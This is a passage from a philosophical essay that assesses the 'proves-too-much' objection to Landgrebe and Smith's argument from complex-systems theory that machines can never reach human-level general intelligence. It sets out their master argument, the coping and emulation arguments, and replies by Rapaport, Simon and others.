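# The proves-too-much objection to complex-systems arguments against machine intelligence

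## The argument that complex systems put machine intelligence out of reach

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the theory of complex systems that no machine will ever match human intelligence. Their examples of complex systems are brains, weather and economies, and they hold that nobody can describe such a system in mathematics accurately enough to build a machine that does what it does. Critics who raise the proves-too-much objection answer that people and animals deal with complex systems all day without any such description, so the reasoning, if it worked, would rule out far more than intelligent machines.

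Landgrebe has a background in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and bioinformatics. He founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, known for his work on ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist, and for using it to organise scientific data. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) praise AI's successes in translation and image recognition and expect many more in similarly narrow tasks, but they deny that anyone will ever build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

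*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* went on sale in August 2022, though its imprint date is 2023. Two years later, the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* devoted an issue to responses from philosophers, computer scientists and others. Hastings (2024) introduced the issue in *In Our Own Image*, noting that the book had come out only a few months before ChatGPT. The book's second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) defends their conclusion against critics who cite theorems about neural networks or the rising test scores of AI systems.

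Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as a human being, or one that can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. They chiefly mean that mathematics alone rules it out, which is a stronger claim than saying that present technology is not up to the task. One of their comparisons is to the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Better hardware does not help, because no such program can exist.

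### Logic systems and complex systems

A system, in the book's sense, is a set of interacting elements together with the behaviour they produce. Landgrebe and Smith call it a *logic system* if the equations of physics and the rules of logic suffice to predict that behaviour almost exactly. A pocket calculator is a logic system, and so, in their view, is every other computer and every other machine. They include computers that run neural networks, which are programs whose settings come from training on data, because a trained network turns inputs into outputs by a fixed calculation. Landgrebe and Smith complain that writers on AI confuse the complex with the merely complicated. An airliner is complicated because it has a great many parts, but it is not complex, because its designers can predict how it will fly. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while its operators have it under control and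 becomes a complex one when they lose control.

The book lists seven properties that make a system complex. Simon (2024) briefly explains each in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, his contribution to the *Cosmos + Taxis* issue, and everyday examples are easy to find.

Complex systems *change and evolve*. A school loses and gains pupils every year, and occasionally it gains a new kind of member, such as a nurse or a set of laptops, which brings new kinds of interaction. The *interactions depend on the elements* involved. A few quantities, such as mass and velocity, are enough to work out how two billiard balls will collide, but the effect of a request in an office depends on whether the director or the trainee makes it, and the trainee may one day be the director. Complex systems also show *force overlay*, meaning that several of the basic forces of physics act in them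 together. Gravity almost entirely determines a planet's path, but when a person gets up from a chair, gravity draws blood towards the legs while nerves and muscles, which work by electrical and chemical processes, tighten the vessels to push it back.

The fourth property is *non-ergodic* behaviour. A process is non-ergodic if the average over one long history differs from the average over many parallel cases, or if there is no such long-run average at all. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Across a large crowd of gamblers, the average amount grows by 5 per cent a round, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a single gambler who starts with 100 and has one win and one loss ends with 90, and over a long run almost every gambler's money shrinks towards nothing by about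 5 per cent a round. The crowd's average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any one gambler. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems, unlike this gamble, are not easy to calculate.

The next property is *drivenness*, which means that energy from outside keeps the system from settling down. Soup keeps churning on a lit stove, but once the stove is off, it cools to room temperature and stays there. Living things get this energy from food. *Context-dependence* means that the border between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, which changes the range of states open to the system. A waiter is part of the background to a conversation at a restaurant table until he joins in, and the conversation can then take directions it could not have taken before. The last property is *chaos*, in which small differences at the start lead to large ones later. A slight error in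 today's wind measurements hardly affects tomorrow's forecast but makes a forecast for a particular afternoon next month worthless.

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has any one of the seven properties; a logic system has none. Simon applies the argument only to "fully complex systems", which have all seven. Both criteria are meant to cover brains, societies and languages. The class has grown over time, and in their 2026 paper Landgrebe and Smith include all organisms and all of inanimate nature.

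The book also describes complex systems in a second way, which changes what the argument has to prove. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, another of the *Cosmos + Taxis* replies, quotes a passage on page 123 in which complex systems are those that no one can model well enough to get predictions reliable enough for technology. If this is read as a definition, complex systems defy modelling by stipulation, and the argument has to show that the brain is complex in this sense. If the seven properties define the class, it is fairly easy to show that the brain belongs to it, but hard to prove that nothing with those properties can be modelled well enough. The argument needs one definition throughout, and the seven properties are the more charitable choice because they don't make the central claim true by definition.

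### What counts as a good enough model

Landgrebe and Smith accept that scientists have useful models of complex systems. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, they say that a machine can achieve a *partial* emulation of the human mind, just as a weather forecast is a partial emulation of the weather. But they say that nobody can have a model that is both *synoptic* and *adequate*, two terms they define on pages 112 and 113 of the book.

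A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or one of its components, or to emulate its behaviour. A model is adequate for a set of requirements if engineers can use it to make an artefact or emulation that meets them all. An adequate model can be almost exact, with errors too small for any experiment to detect, or approximate, as long as its errors don't affect whether the requirements are met.

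Whether a model is adequate depends on what it is used for. Tomorrow's weather forecast is adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella but not for timing a rocket launch to the minute. Simon gives an example from spaceflight. Physicists have no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity, and such paths can be chaotic. NASA still landed a spacecraft on an asteroid some 200 million miles away and brought samples home, because approximate calculations were good enough. The claim that a system "has no adequate model" is therefore incomplete until someone states the requirements the model must meet.

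The requirements for AGI ought to come from its definition, which asks for coping at least about as well as people do. That standard is modest in one respect, since people are often wrong. Elsewhere the book seems to ask for more. Rapaport quotes its remark on page 159 that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments, and he takes Landgrebe and Smith to be demanding a perfect emulation, a reading they reject. Their claim that no adequate model of a complex system is possible depends a good deal on which of the two standards they are applying.

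### The master argument

One more term needs explaining before the argument itself. In the book a *simulation* imitates how a process unfolds, so that from data about its beginning one can infer its end. An *emulation* imitates the behaviour of one thing by means of another. The foreword sets out the whole case in terms of emulation, in a simplified form with labelled steps. In slightly different words it runs:

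- A1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
- A2. They can get such technology only by writing software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, that is, the brain and nervous system as the basis of thought.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, they need a mathematical model with which they can predict that behaviour.
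- B2. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid. B4 follows from the three steps before it, and C follows from A1, A2 and B4, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. A1 is a matter of definition, but the other premises are all open to dispute. Two of them matter enough in what follows to need names.

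B2 is the *impossibility premise* that no complex system can have an adequate and synoptic mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith give a short deductive argument for it on page 116 of the book. Every computer program reduces to a combination of a few basic mathematical functions, and a model composed of such functions, they say, is always a model of a logic system. Simon does not think this argument works, because a calculation that runs inside a logic system may still represent something outside it that is not a logic system. He gives more weight to the long survey in chapter 8, where Landgrebe and Smith argue that each available modelling method, from neural networks to models of evolutionary processes, fails on systems with the seven properties.

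A survey of known methods cannot rule out unknown ones. This is Rapaport's main complaint, and he thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that AGI is out of reach of current mathematics. They reply by likening their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, a result that few people expect future physics to overturn. Smith, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), said that it would take "a revolution in mathematics" more significant than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." This is a strong reason to doubt that the mathematics will be developed. But it falls short of the kind of proof that exists for the halting problem, which the book's primary sense of "impossible" implies.

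B1 is a special case of the *engineering premise*, the broader claim that people can build an artefact to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Without this premise, B2 would describe a limit of science but imply nothing about what engineers can make. If someone could build an intelligent machine by trial and error, for example, and find out what it does by running it, they would not need a predictive model.

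### Two routes to the same conclusion

Rapaport points out that there are two complex systems in play, the human brain and the world in which an intelligent being has to act. The master argument is about the brain. But a machine that is supposed to live among weather, markets and people has to deal with those as well, and they are no easier to model. Simon separates the two lines of thought into a *coping argument*, which is about the surroundings, and an *emulation argument*, which is about the brain. The wording is his own. The coping argument goes like this:

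1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. People cope.
3. If human brains are computers, people cope if and only if they adequately and synoptically model some of those systems, namely the ones in their surroundings.
4. Therefore human brains are not computers.

This conclusion is about brains and Landgrebe and Smith's is about machines, but the first leads easily to the second. If a computer can cope with complex surroundings only by modelling them adequately and synoptically, and no such model is possible, then no computer can cope with them. People do cope, so they must be doing something a computer cannot. On Simon's reading, Landgrebe and Smith think this is dynamical coupling, a continuous mutual influence between an organism and its surroundings that replaces calculation.

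The emulation argument has the same first premise, plus the premise that brains are among the systems that lack an adequate and synoptic model. Without such a model, nobody can reproduce a brain in a computer with the fidelity that whole brain emulation requires, and if nobody can do that, brains are not computers. Apart from this last step, which again shifts the question to brains, the argument repeats the B-series of the master argument.

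Landgrebe and Smith do not accept the coping argument as theirs. Simon finds it mainly in an article they published in 2021, and he regards the emulation argument as the book's addition. Dropping the coping argument would still be a mistake, because the ability to cope is part of Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI. Their 2026 summary of their position is also very close to the coping argument, since they say that the models a machine would need for cognitive behaviour in open-ended, non-ergodic *environments* are unachievable.

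By itself, the emulation argument applies only to machines that copy the human brain. Engineers might build an intelligent machine that works differently, just as they built aeroplanes that do not flap their wings. A2 is meant to rule this out, and Landgrebe and Smith give separate reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The coping argument covers every design, because any machine would have to get by in the same complicated world. Simon himself rejects both arguments, and he rejects the coping argument because he thinks the word "cope" changes its meaning between the premises.

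### What it is to prove too much

An argument proves too much if its premises would also establish something known to be false. In the classic case, from the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because God is by definition the greatest being anyone can conceive, and a being that exists is greater than one that does not. Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island, since an island that exists is greater than one that does not. There is no such island, so something must be wrong with Anselm's argument.

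Gaunilo did not have to say what was wrong with Anselm's argument. In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic may mean by the charge. If the argument is valid, so that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, then at least one premise must be false. If the premises are true, the argument's form must be at fault. Or the critic may claim only that the premises give less than conclusive support, since equally good ones support something implausible. In every case the objection shows that the argument has a fault but does not identify it.

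Showing that an argument proves too much does not show that its conclusion is false. God may exist even if Anselm failed to prove it, and AGI may be impossible even if Landgrebe and Smith have not shown why. The objection also depends on a real parallel between the two cases. A defender of Anselm can say that God and islands differ in a way that affects a premise. For instance, "the greatest conceivable island" may have no clear meaning, because one could always add another palm tree. If the difference is real, the objection fails. The defender can also accept the unwelcome result, but hardly anyone would accept that an imaginary island exists.

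The critic of Landgrebe and Smith applies their argument to people and animals. Both cope with weather, markets and one another without an adequate and synoptic model of any of these. The critic concludes that coping with a complex system does not require such a model, so the lack of one does not prove that a machine must fail.

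## How the objection is stated and which premise it hits

Critics have made the proves-too-much objection in several ways, not all against the same premise. Some versions depend on assumptions about physics and computation that Landgrebe and Smith can reject, while others rely only on claims that the two already accept.

### What computers cannot do and people can

In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten published *Your Book Review*, an account of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that reduces the book's argument to four steps, including the impossibility premise. A commenter asked whether Landgrebe and Smith "engage with how this argument proves too much". The commenter wrote that if mathematics makes a task impossible for a computer, it also makes the task impossible for a person. It follows that if people do something, mathematics does not prevent a computer from doing it.

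Other readers saw that this assumes a lot. One answered that materialists, who think people are wholly physical, will accept it, and that for everyone else it is a matter of faith. Another pointed out that materialism isn't enough, because people could be wholly physical and the laws of physics could still allow processes that no computer, or none of a reasonable size, can calculate.

The point about computability matters more here, because Landgrebe and Smith assume that all complex systems obey physical laws and count mental events as physical events in the brain. But they deny that anyone can use those laws to work out what a brain will do. The comment's version of the objection therefore has little force against them. They can say that the brain does physically what no computer can do by calculation, and the comment gives no reason to think otherwise.

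A reader who disagreed with the comment came closer to a good version of the objection, apparently without meaning to. To show that people may be able to do what computers cannot, this reader wrote that people deal constructively all the time with things that nobody seems able to model, "Like each other." Someone replied that a wing deals constructively with the turbulence at its tip, which nobody could feasibly calculate in detail, although a wing is a lump of metal or plastic that does no mathematics. The first reader thought this a poor comparison, since a wing has no intentions, but both sides agreed that people get on with one another without mathematical models. A wing is very different from a conversation partner, and its designers had models of their own. Still, it is an artefact that works in complex surroundings without containing a model of them, so this ability is not limited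 to living things.

### Acting on partial models

Rapaport's version does not depend on whether physics is computable. On page 88 of the book, Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport answers, "But we do it", and asks why an AI could not. He wonders whether people are supposed to have some mysterious vital power that machines must lack.

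Rapaport explains that people do it by acting on partial models, an idea he takes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (who is unconnected with the argument under discussion). Smith wrote in 1985 that every model must leave things out. A thinker who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Rapaport also borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. The pilot of a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know the position of every atom of gas in it, and would fly worse with that information. So Rapaport thinks partial models may be necessary for intelligence as well as good enough for it.

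Rapaport applies the objection to self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith say (p. 179) that such cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that this is impossible where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replies that human drivers have nothing like it either. He would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if some are of a new kind.

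Rapaport also gives a broader version of the objection, about science. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model exactly how the basic forces of physics interact in a complex system. By that reasoning, he says, there could be no scientific theory of anything in the physical world, yet scientists understand a good deal of it. This version is easier to answer, because the impossibility premise allows for partial and approximate models. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that science can model complex systems "only partially, approximately, and for limited purposes", which is a fair description of much successful science.

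But if partial and approximate models are good enough to forecast tomorrow's weather, anyone who gives this answer has to explain why they could never be good enough for a machine that has to hold a conversation. The 2026 paper concludes directly from the models being partial that no program can reproduce what complex systems do. That inference needs a further premise, that a partial model would not be enough, and Rapaport is attacking that premise.

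Landgrebe and Smith replied to their critics in the same issue of *Cosmos + Taxis*. They say Rapaport wrongly attributes to them the premise that only a perfect emulation of the human mind would amount to AGI, and they count 33 uses of "perfect" and related words in his essay. They argue that nobody can model a complex system of this sort at any level of exactness. Their example is a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. Nobody understands how the parrot does this, so nobody knows how to build something that does the same.

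Landgrebe and Smith are right about the definitions. Rapaport writes that by "adequate" they mean "perfect", but their definition allows approximations whose errors don't matter for the purpose in hand. However, this correction only moves the problem to the impossibility premise. If the purpose is to cope about as well as people do, an adequate model is any model good enough for that, and it is nearly a truism that a machine that copes by using a model needs an adequate one. But the impossibility premise then becomes the claim that no model of a complex system could be good enough for coping at a human level, which does not follow from the seven properties. For example, chaos spoils long-range weather forecasts, but a model of the weather can still be good enough for choosing clothes as sensibly as people do.

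If an adequate model instead has to give accurate predictions far ahead, the impossibility premise is much easier to believe. But people cope without any such model, so it is no longer obvious why a machine would need one. Landgrebe and Smith need a single standard of adequacy that no model can meet but that a machine's model would have to meet for the machine to cope. They have not said what that standard is. The parrot doesn't help here, because it belongs to the emulation argument. Our ignorance of how a parrot copes is a reason to doubt that anyone can copy a parrot, but it has no bearing on whether coping takes an adequate model of the forest.

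### What it means to cope

Simon finds a similar ambiguity in the word "cope", which he raised briefly in a review of the book (Simon 2023) and develops in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* He grants the impossibility premise for the sake of argument and leaves aside what the body does on its own, such as digestion. That leaves premise 2 of the coping argument, that people cope, and premise 3, that if their brains are computers, they cope if and only if they have adequate and synoptic models of some of the systems around them.

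Premise 2 is false if coping with a system means doing as well as one would with an adequate and synoptic model of it, because people don't meet that demanding standard. Someone with such a model of the stock market could predict prices as accurately as she needed and make money from every turn. Hardly anyone comes close, and most investors fail to beat the market. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so Simon suggests packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People also offend friends without meaning to and vote for con men. They rely on rules of thumb, which usually work well but sometimes lead them badly astray, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed.

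Now suppose that coping takes less than this, and muddling through is enough. Then people do cope, but premise 3 is hard to defend. Half of it is easy to accept, since anyone who had adequate and synoptic models of the surrounding systems, and could use them quickly enough, would cope. But the argument needs the other half, that a computer could not cope without such models. Simon sees no reason to believe this. Simple rules of thumb are among the easiest things to compute. In his review, he adds that computer models of hurricanes, though imperfect, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with them.

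The dilemma is a good one, but its two halves are not equally strong. Simon calls premise 3 false, "or at least unsupported", but he establishes only that it is unsupported. His positive evidence is that computers can run an enormous range of algorithms and that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. This shows that computers are very general tools, but not that anyone can get them to do what a good conversationalist or a crow does.

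There are also many levels of competence between barely coping and mastery. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. Many people do these things well, though nobody does them by predicting the children or the heckler. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore hold that human coping, while far short of mastery, is still beyond any computer that lacks adequate models. That position is consistent, but whether it is true depends on what machines without such models turn out to be able to do, which cannot be inferred from the impossibility premise.

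Landgrebe and Smith do not try to avoid the dilemma this way. They accept it ("Very well. We agree") and say that it is no concern of theirs, because the coping argument is Simon's and he is welcome to fix it. One of their reasons for not making the argument is that it mentions people's environmental niche. They say that humans have no niche because human intelligence can be applied to any subject, place or time. This hardly matters, since the premise would work just as well with the word "surroundings". In the same reply, they themselves write that people always live among overlapping and changing complex systems and have evolved to cope with them.

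They then say that premises 1 and 3 are both false. But premise 1 is a weaker form of their own thesis, B2, covering *some* complex systems where B2 covers all of them. If premise 1 were false, B2 would be false too, and the master argument would fail. They probably meant premise 2, which is false if coping means mastery. They can't have changed their minds, because the same reply restates the impossibility premise more than once.

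Landgrebe and Smith's rejection of premise 3 also needs interpretation. In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. On that reading, the falsity of premise 3 would imply that human brains *are* computers, which Landgrebe and Smith emphatically deny. They presumably mean that being a computer does not entail needing these models to cope. But this is what the critic wants them to concede. If a computer might cope without adequate and synoptic models of its surroundings, then the complexity of those surroundings does not rule out AGI, and their whole case must rest on the emulation argument.

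### Where the book depends on the coping argument

The concession weakens Landgrebe and Smith's case only if their book uses the coping argument. Several of the passages that Rapaport quotes from the book do use it, or something very close to it.

| Page | What Landgrebe and Smith claim | What nobody can model well enough | How well the machine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Machines fall short of higher animals because AI agents have to cope with an environment that complex systems generate | The surroundings | As well as higher animals |
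| 88 | Nobody can collect the data to train a network for any given conversation | Conversation | Respond appropriately to the conversation as a whole |
| 159 | Inexact predictions will not do for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks in natural environments | Complex systems in general | Predict exactly |
| 179 | Self-driving cars need a reliability that is out of reach where complex systems are involved | Traffic and roads | Match the reliability of mathematical proof |
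| 243 | Computers need models, language has no adequate one, and inadequate ones lead to failure | Language and conversation | Recognise an urgent cry for help and understand a pun |

None of these passages is mainly about copying a brain. Page 243 comes closest to stating the whole coping argument, which is that a computer must have a model, no adequate model exists of what it has to deal with, and so it fails. On page 60 the problem is the environment itself. Simon's summary of the book also starts with the need to cope in open and chaotic environments, then turns to emulation.

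Landgrebe and Smith argue that even a machine built to emulate human mental activity would need subsystems to deal with the vast and changing range of environments in which people act. They draw this lesson from *One Boy's Day*, which they describe in their introduction. In that book, the psychologist Roger Barker and a colleague recorded everything that a seven-year-old called Raymond did on 26 April 1949 in a small Kansas town. The record runs to some 450 pages and ties each of his acts to a particular setting. Such a machine may need those subsystems, but Raymond dealt with his part of that range without an adequate and synoptic model of his surroundings.

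In the last column of the table, the standard from page 60 fits the definition of AGI on page xi, which requires only coping about as well as people do, but the standards from pages 159 and 179 do not. A supply teacher who takes over a class for the day is substituting for someone in a complex task, with only the vaguest idea of what the pupils will do next. By the standard on page 159, she could not do the job. By the standard on page 179, no human would be fit to hold a driving licence. If Landgrebe and Smith mean these two standards seriously, a machine could satisfy their definition of AGI and still fail to meet the standards. If they don't, the passages give no reason to think that AGI is impossible.

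The passage on page 243 is harder to judge. Rapaport correctly points out that people also freeze in emergencies and miss puns, but a machine that did so ten times as often would still fall short of the definition. The passage makes sense as a claim that machines will fail more often than people do. Supporting that claim requires comparing how often each fails, and the absence of an adequate model of language does not provide that comparison.

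The argument about data has a similar gap. In their reply to another contributor, Landgrebe and Smith say that after a few exchanges a conversation can have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody can collect enough examples to train a machine. But the number of courses is just as large for a child learning to talk, who hears only a tiny fraction of them. Landgrebe and Smith's explanation of how people manage, as Rapaport summarises it, is that speakers share linguistic abilities and background knowledge, the words narrow down what the other person could mean, and speakers interpret what they hear in the light of their own intentions. This is quite plausible, and it does not involve an adequate model of language. The number of possible conversations does not show whether a machine could have these resources.

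### The objection step by step

The best version of the objection uses "cope" throughout in the modest sense in which people and animals do cope. It does not claim that physics is computable or that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection.

- O1. No complex system can have an adequate and synoptic mathematical model.
- O2. Nothing can cope with a complex system unless it has an adequate and synoptic mathematical model of that system.
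- O3. Human beings, the weather and markets are complex systems.
- O4. Therefore nothing can cope with human beings, the weather or markets.
- O5. But people cope with all three, and animals cope with the weather and with one another.
- O6. Therefore O1, O2 and O3 are not all true.

The argument is valid, since O4 follows from the three premises before it and O5 contradicts O4. Landgrebe and Smith can't easily give up O1, the impossibility premise, or O3, which lists their own examples. They also accept O5, at least for people, since they say people have evolved to cope. The remaining premise they could reject is O2.

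Someone less committed to their theory might reject O1 instead. Perhaps people have excellent models of one another without knowing it, and these are adequate for everyday purposes. That would not help the coping argument, which needs both O1 and O2. Either people cope by using adequate models, in which case such models are possible, or they cope without them, in which case coping does not require them.

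Human social life and animal learning are evidence for O5. The human cases are more impressive, but the animal cases matter for two reasons. First, a person might have a rough theory of how other people behave, and a critic could wonder whether a better theory underlies it, whereas a crow is unlikely to have a mathematical model of anything. Second, Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will reach even the level of a crow, so how crows cope bears on a claim they make.

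Landgrebe and Smith can answer that they never asserted O2. They need only the narrower premise that no *machine* can cope with a complex system unless it has an adequate and synoptic model of it. This premise is consistent with O1, O3 and O5 as long as people and animals are not machines, and Landgrebe and Smith say they are not. Strictly speaking, then, the objection refutes O2 but not the narrower premise.

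The objection leaves the claim about machines standing but removes its most natural support, which is complexity alone. If someone says that no adult could ever learn Finnish because it has fifteen grammatical cases, one can reply that Finnish children learn it. This doesn't prove that adults can, since children may learn languages in some special way. But then the argument depends on a difference between children and adults, and the fifteen cases are not enough to explain why adults would fail. Landgrebe and Smith likewise cannot appeal just to the complexity of weather, markets and people. They need a reason why complexity should stop machines when it does not stop crows, and the one they offer is that a computer is a different kind of system from a brain.

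### What would count against the emulation argument

None of this bears directly on the emulation argument, which is about what builders need to know. A dog can get on with its owner without a mathematical model of her, but that doesn't show that it could build a person. A counterexample would have to be something capable that somebody built without a model of it.

Landgrebe and Smith supply a counterexample themselves, though not a very useful one. In their reply to the critics, they ask whether people can create intelligence without mathematics and answer "Certainly", giving the conception of children as one way. Parents have no predictive model of a child's brain, and evolution had no model of anything, so intelligence can come into existence without anyone having modelled it. But parents don't design their children, and Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they were talking about engineering.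 An artefact would count against the engineering premise if it met the requirements people built it to meet, although nobody had a model that predicted what it would do. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought AI research was already heading this way, with training processes that produce vast and incomprehensible models which nevertheless do things.

Rapaport quotes a different sort of example from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people still do not understand feathers but can fly. This counts against A2 but not against the engineering premise, because engineers have good models of aeroplanes even if they have none of feathers. It is easy to confuse a model of the machine with a model of the thing it copies. In their 2023 reply to Søgaard, Landgrebe and Smith credit the mathematician Alan Turing with the point that a machine can emulate only what someone can model mathematically,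 which concerns the thing being copied. A machine that did not copy the brain could be perfectly predictable to its builders or beyond their power to predict.

Simon attacks the emulation argument by asking what an emulation has to reproduce, not by offering a counterexample. Nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to say which houses it will hit, but Simon notes that meteorologists can model a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy a particular person so exactly that the copy makes every choice she makes, but still possible to build something with human-level intelligence. He also gives the example of the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It forced beats onto a grid and could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but people still made music with it. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that whatever a computer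 leaves out is essential to intelligence, not just to copying a human exactly.

This also weakens their claim on page 198, which Rapaport quotes, that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its results diverge from reality exponentially fast. That divergence is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will do next year, but less of one for building an intelligent machine. Identical twins diverge all their lives, and neither becomes less intelligent by failing to predict or imitate the other.

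Simon does not claim to have shown that a computer can have human-level intelligence. He allows that if people coped by means no computer could reproduce, a machine could not belong to the same type, even if its builders departed freely from the details of the brain. To rule out this kind of emulation, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that human coping depends on such means. So the examples of people and animals matter to the emulation argument after all, because they are the evidence for what coping involves.

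## The reply that brains and computers are different kinds of system

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that people and animals get by among complex systems without modelling them because people and animals are themselves complex systems. A computer, on this view, is a logic system that does only what its program determines. The success of people and crows would then be no evidence about machines.

Landgrebe and Smith state the positive half of this reply near the end of their 2026 paper. They say that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the human brain responds to them adequately "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. They take this definition from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal behaves intelligently when it suddenly responds appropriately, without trial and error, to a situation new to it and to its species.

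The negative half concerns a computer's *phase space*, the set of all the states it can be in. Landgrebe and Smith explained in 2021 that the variables describing a logic system stay the same, whereas a complex system keeps acquiring new ones. A child acquires some when she learns to walk, swim or play tag. A mathematical model has a fixed list of variables and goes wrong once something important is missing from the list. Their example is a self-driving car on a road where a flock of birds flies past at low altitude just as a child runs out after a ball. The car has only the variables that its designers or training data supplied. A human driver brakes even if she has never seen this combination either.

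Put together, the reply runs as follows:

- R1. Whatever a computer does, it does by executing a mathematical model with a fixed set of variables.
- R2. So a computer can respond aptly to its surroundings only if that model is adequate to them.
- R3. No such model is adequate to complex surroundings.
- R4. Brains do not respond by executing a model, so R2 does not apply to them.

If this reply works, it gives Landgrebe and Smith the reason they need for thinking that machines must have adequate models in order to cope, although people and animals need not. R3 restates the impossibility premise. The weak point is the step from R1 to R2, where the word "model" changes meaning. A program is a mathematical description of what the *computer* will do, but it need not describe anything in the computer's surroundings. For example, a program that sorts names alphabetically determines the computer's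 every step, but it contains no model of the people named, and it will work on the names of people who are not yet born.

Simon's example of the Watt governor is closer to coping. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, and it is often cited by defenders of dynamical coupling, the continuous mutual influence between an organism and its surroundings. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and narrow the steam valve, which slows the engine; when it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens. Nothing in the governor represents the load on the engine or predicts how it will change. But as Simon points out, the governor is reliable and predictable, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to count it as a logic system. Controlling a steam valve is much simpler than holding a conversation, but a logic system can evidently deal with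 changes in its surroundings without having a model of them.

The fixed phase space is also less of a limitation than it seems. A typewriter has a fixed set of keys, yet a novelist can use it to write a new word, because its fixed states can represent new things. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that a computer's fixed states cannot represent new things well enough for coping, and this does not follow from the states being fixed.

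Being a complex system also does not explain why people do so well. Something more about brains must make the difference, because other complex systems do badly. Simon remarks that a hurricane is very complex and chaotic but does not survive for long. Landgrebe and Smith themselves mention the housefly, which cannot adapt to a window pane and behaves erratically behind one.

### How sharp the division is

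The reply also assumes that systems fall into two kinds. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction*, argues instead that complexity is a matter of degree. If he is right, the difference between a brain and a computer may still be very large, but a defender of the reply would have to say how much complexity a system needs in order to cope.

Landgrebe and Smith's criteria make it hard to draw a line between complex systems and logic systems. They say that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex. One of these is drivenness, and a running laptop seems to have it, because it takes in energy from outside that keeps it from reaching equilibrium. They saw the difficulty in 2021 and answered that the energy a laptop gives off is mostly irrelevant to its main function. They likewise called a steam engine a logic system with regard to its main function and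 a complex system with regard to what happens in its boiler.

This is a sensible answer, but it makes the classification depend on the function being considered. The question is then whether the brain is complex *with regard to thinking*, not just whether there is complexity somewhere in the head. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, Landgrebe and Smith replied that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of it. The air around a laptop's fan is turbulent too, and the laptop would soon fail without it, but the turbulence plays no part in the calculation. A better example is their claim that electric currents spread through the brain in a way that has features of turbulence and underlies consciousness. Simon reports that models and brain imaging suggest that activity in the cortex may be chaotic or weakly chaotic in some cases, and adds that researchers can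 also model decision-making without chaos.

Landgrebe and Smith might prefer to settle the matter by definition. In their reply to the critics, they say that a machine is a logic system that people plan and create for an intended behaviour, and that any device still to be invented would be one too. This trivially implies that no machine is complex, but it doesn't rule out people making a complex artefact that the definition wouldn't count as a machine. By their own account, a nuclear reactor out of control is something people built that has become a complex system. The reactor isn't intelligent, but the example means that the claim about what people can build needs a separate argument.

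### The argument on page 116

Landgrebe and Smith try to supply one on page 116 of the book. Their argument begins with a result from the 1930s, associated with the logician Alonzo Church and with Turing, that everything a computer can calculate comes from a few trivial operations and rules for combining and repeating them. These operations include adding one to a number and picking an item from a list. Addition is just adding one repeatedly, and multiplication is repeated addition. So a model can run on a computer only if it is equivalent to some combination of these operations.

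Landgrebe and Smith further argue that any model of this kind is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex one. When the model runs, it becomes a process of the computer, which is itself a logic system and not part of the complex system that the model approximates. They conclude that no program can be an adequate and synoptic model of a complex system.

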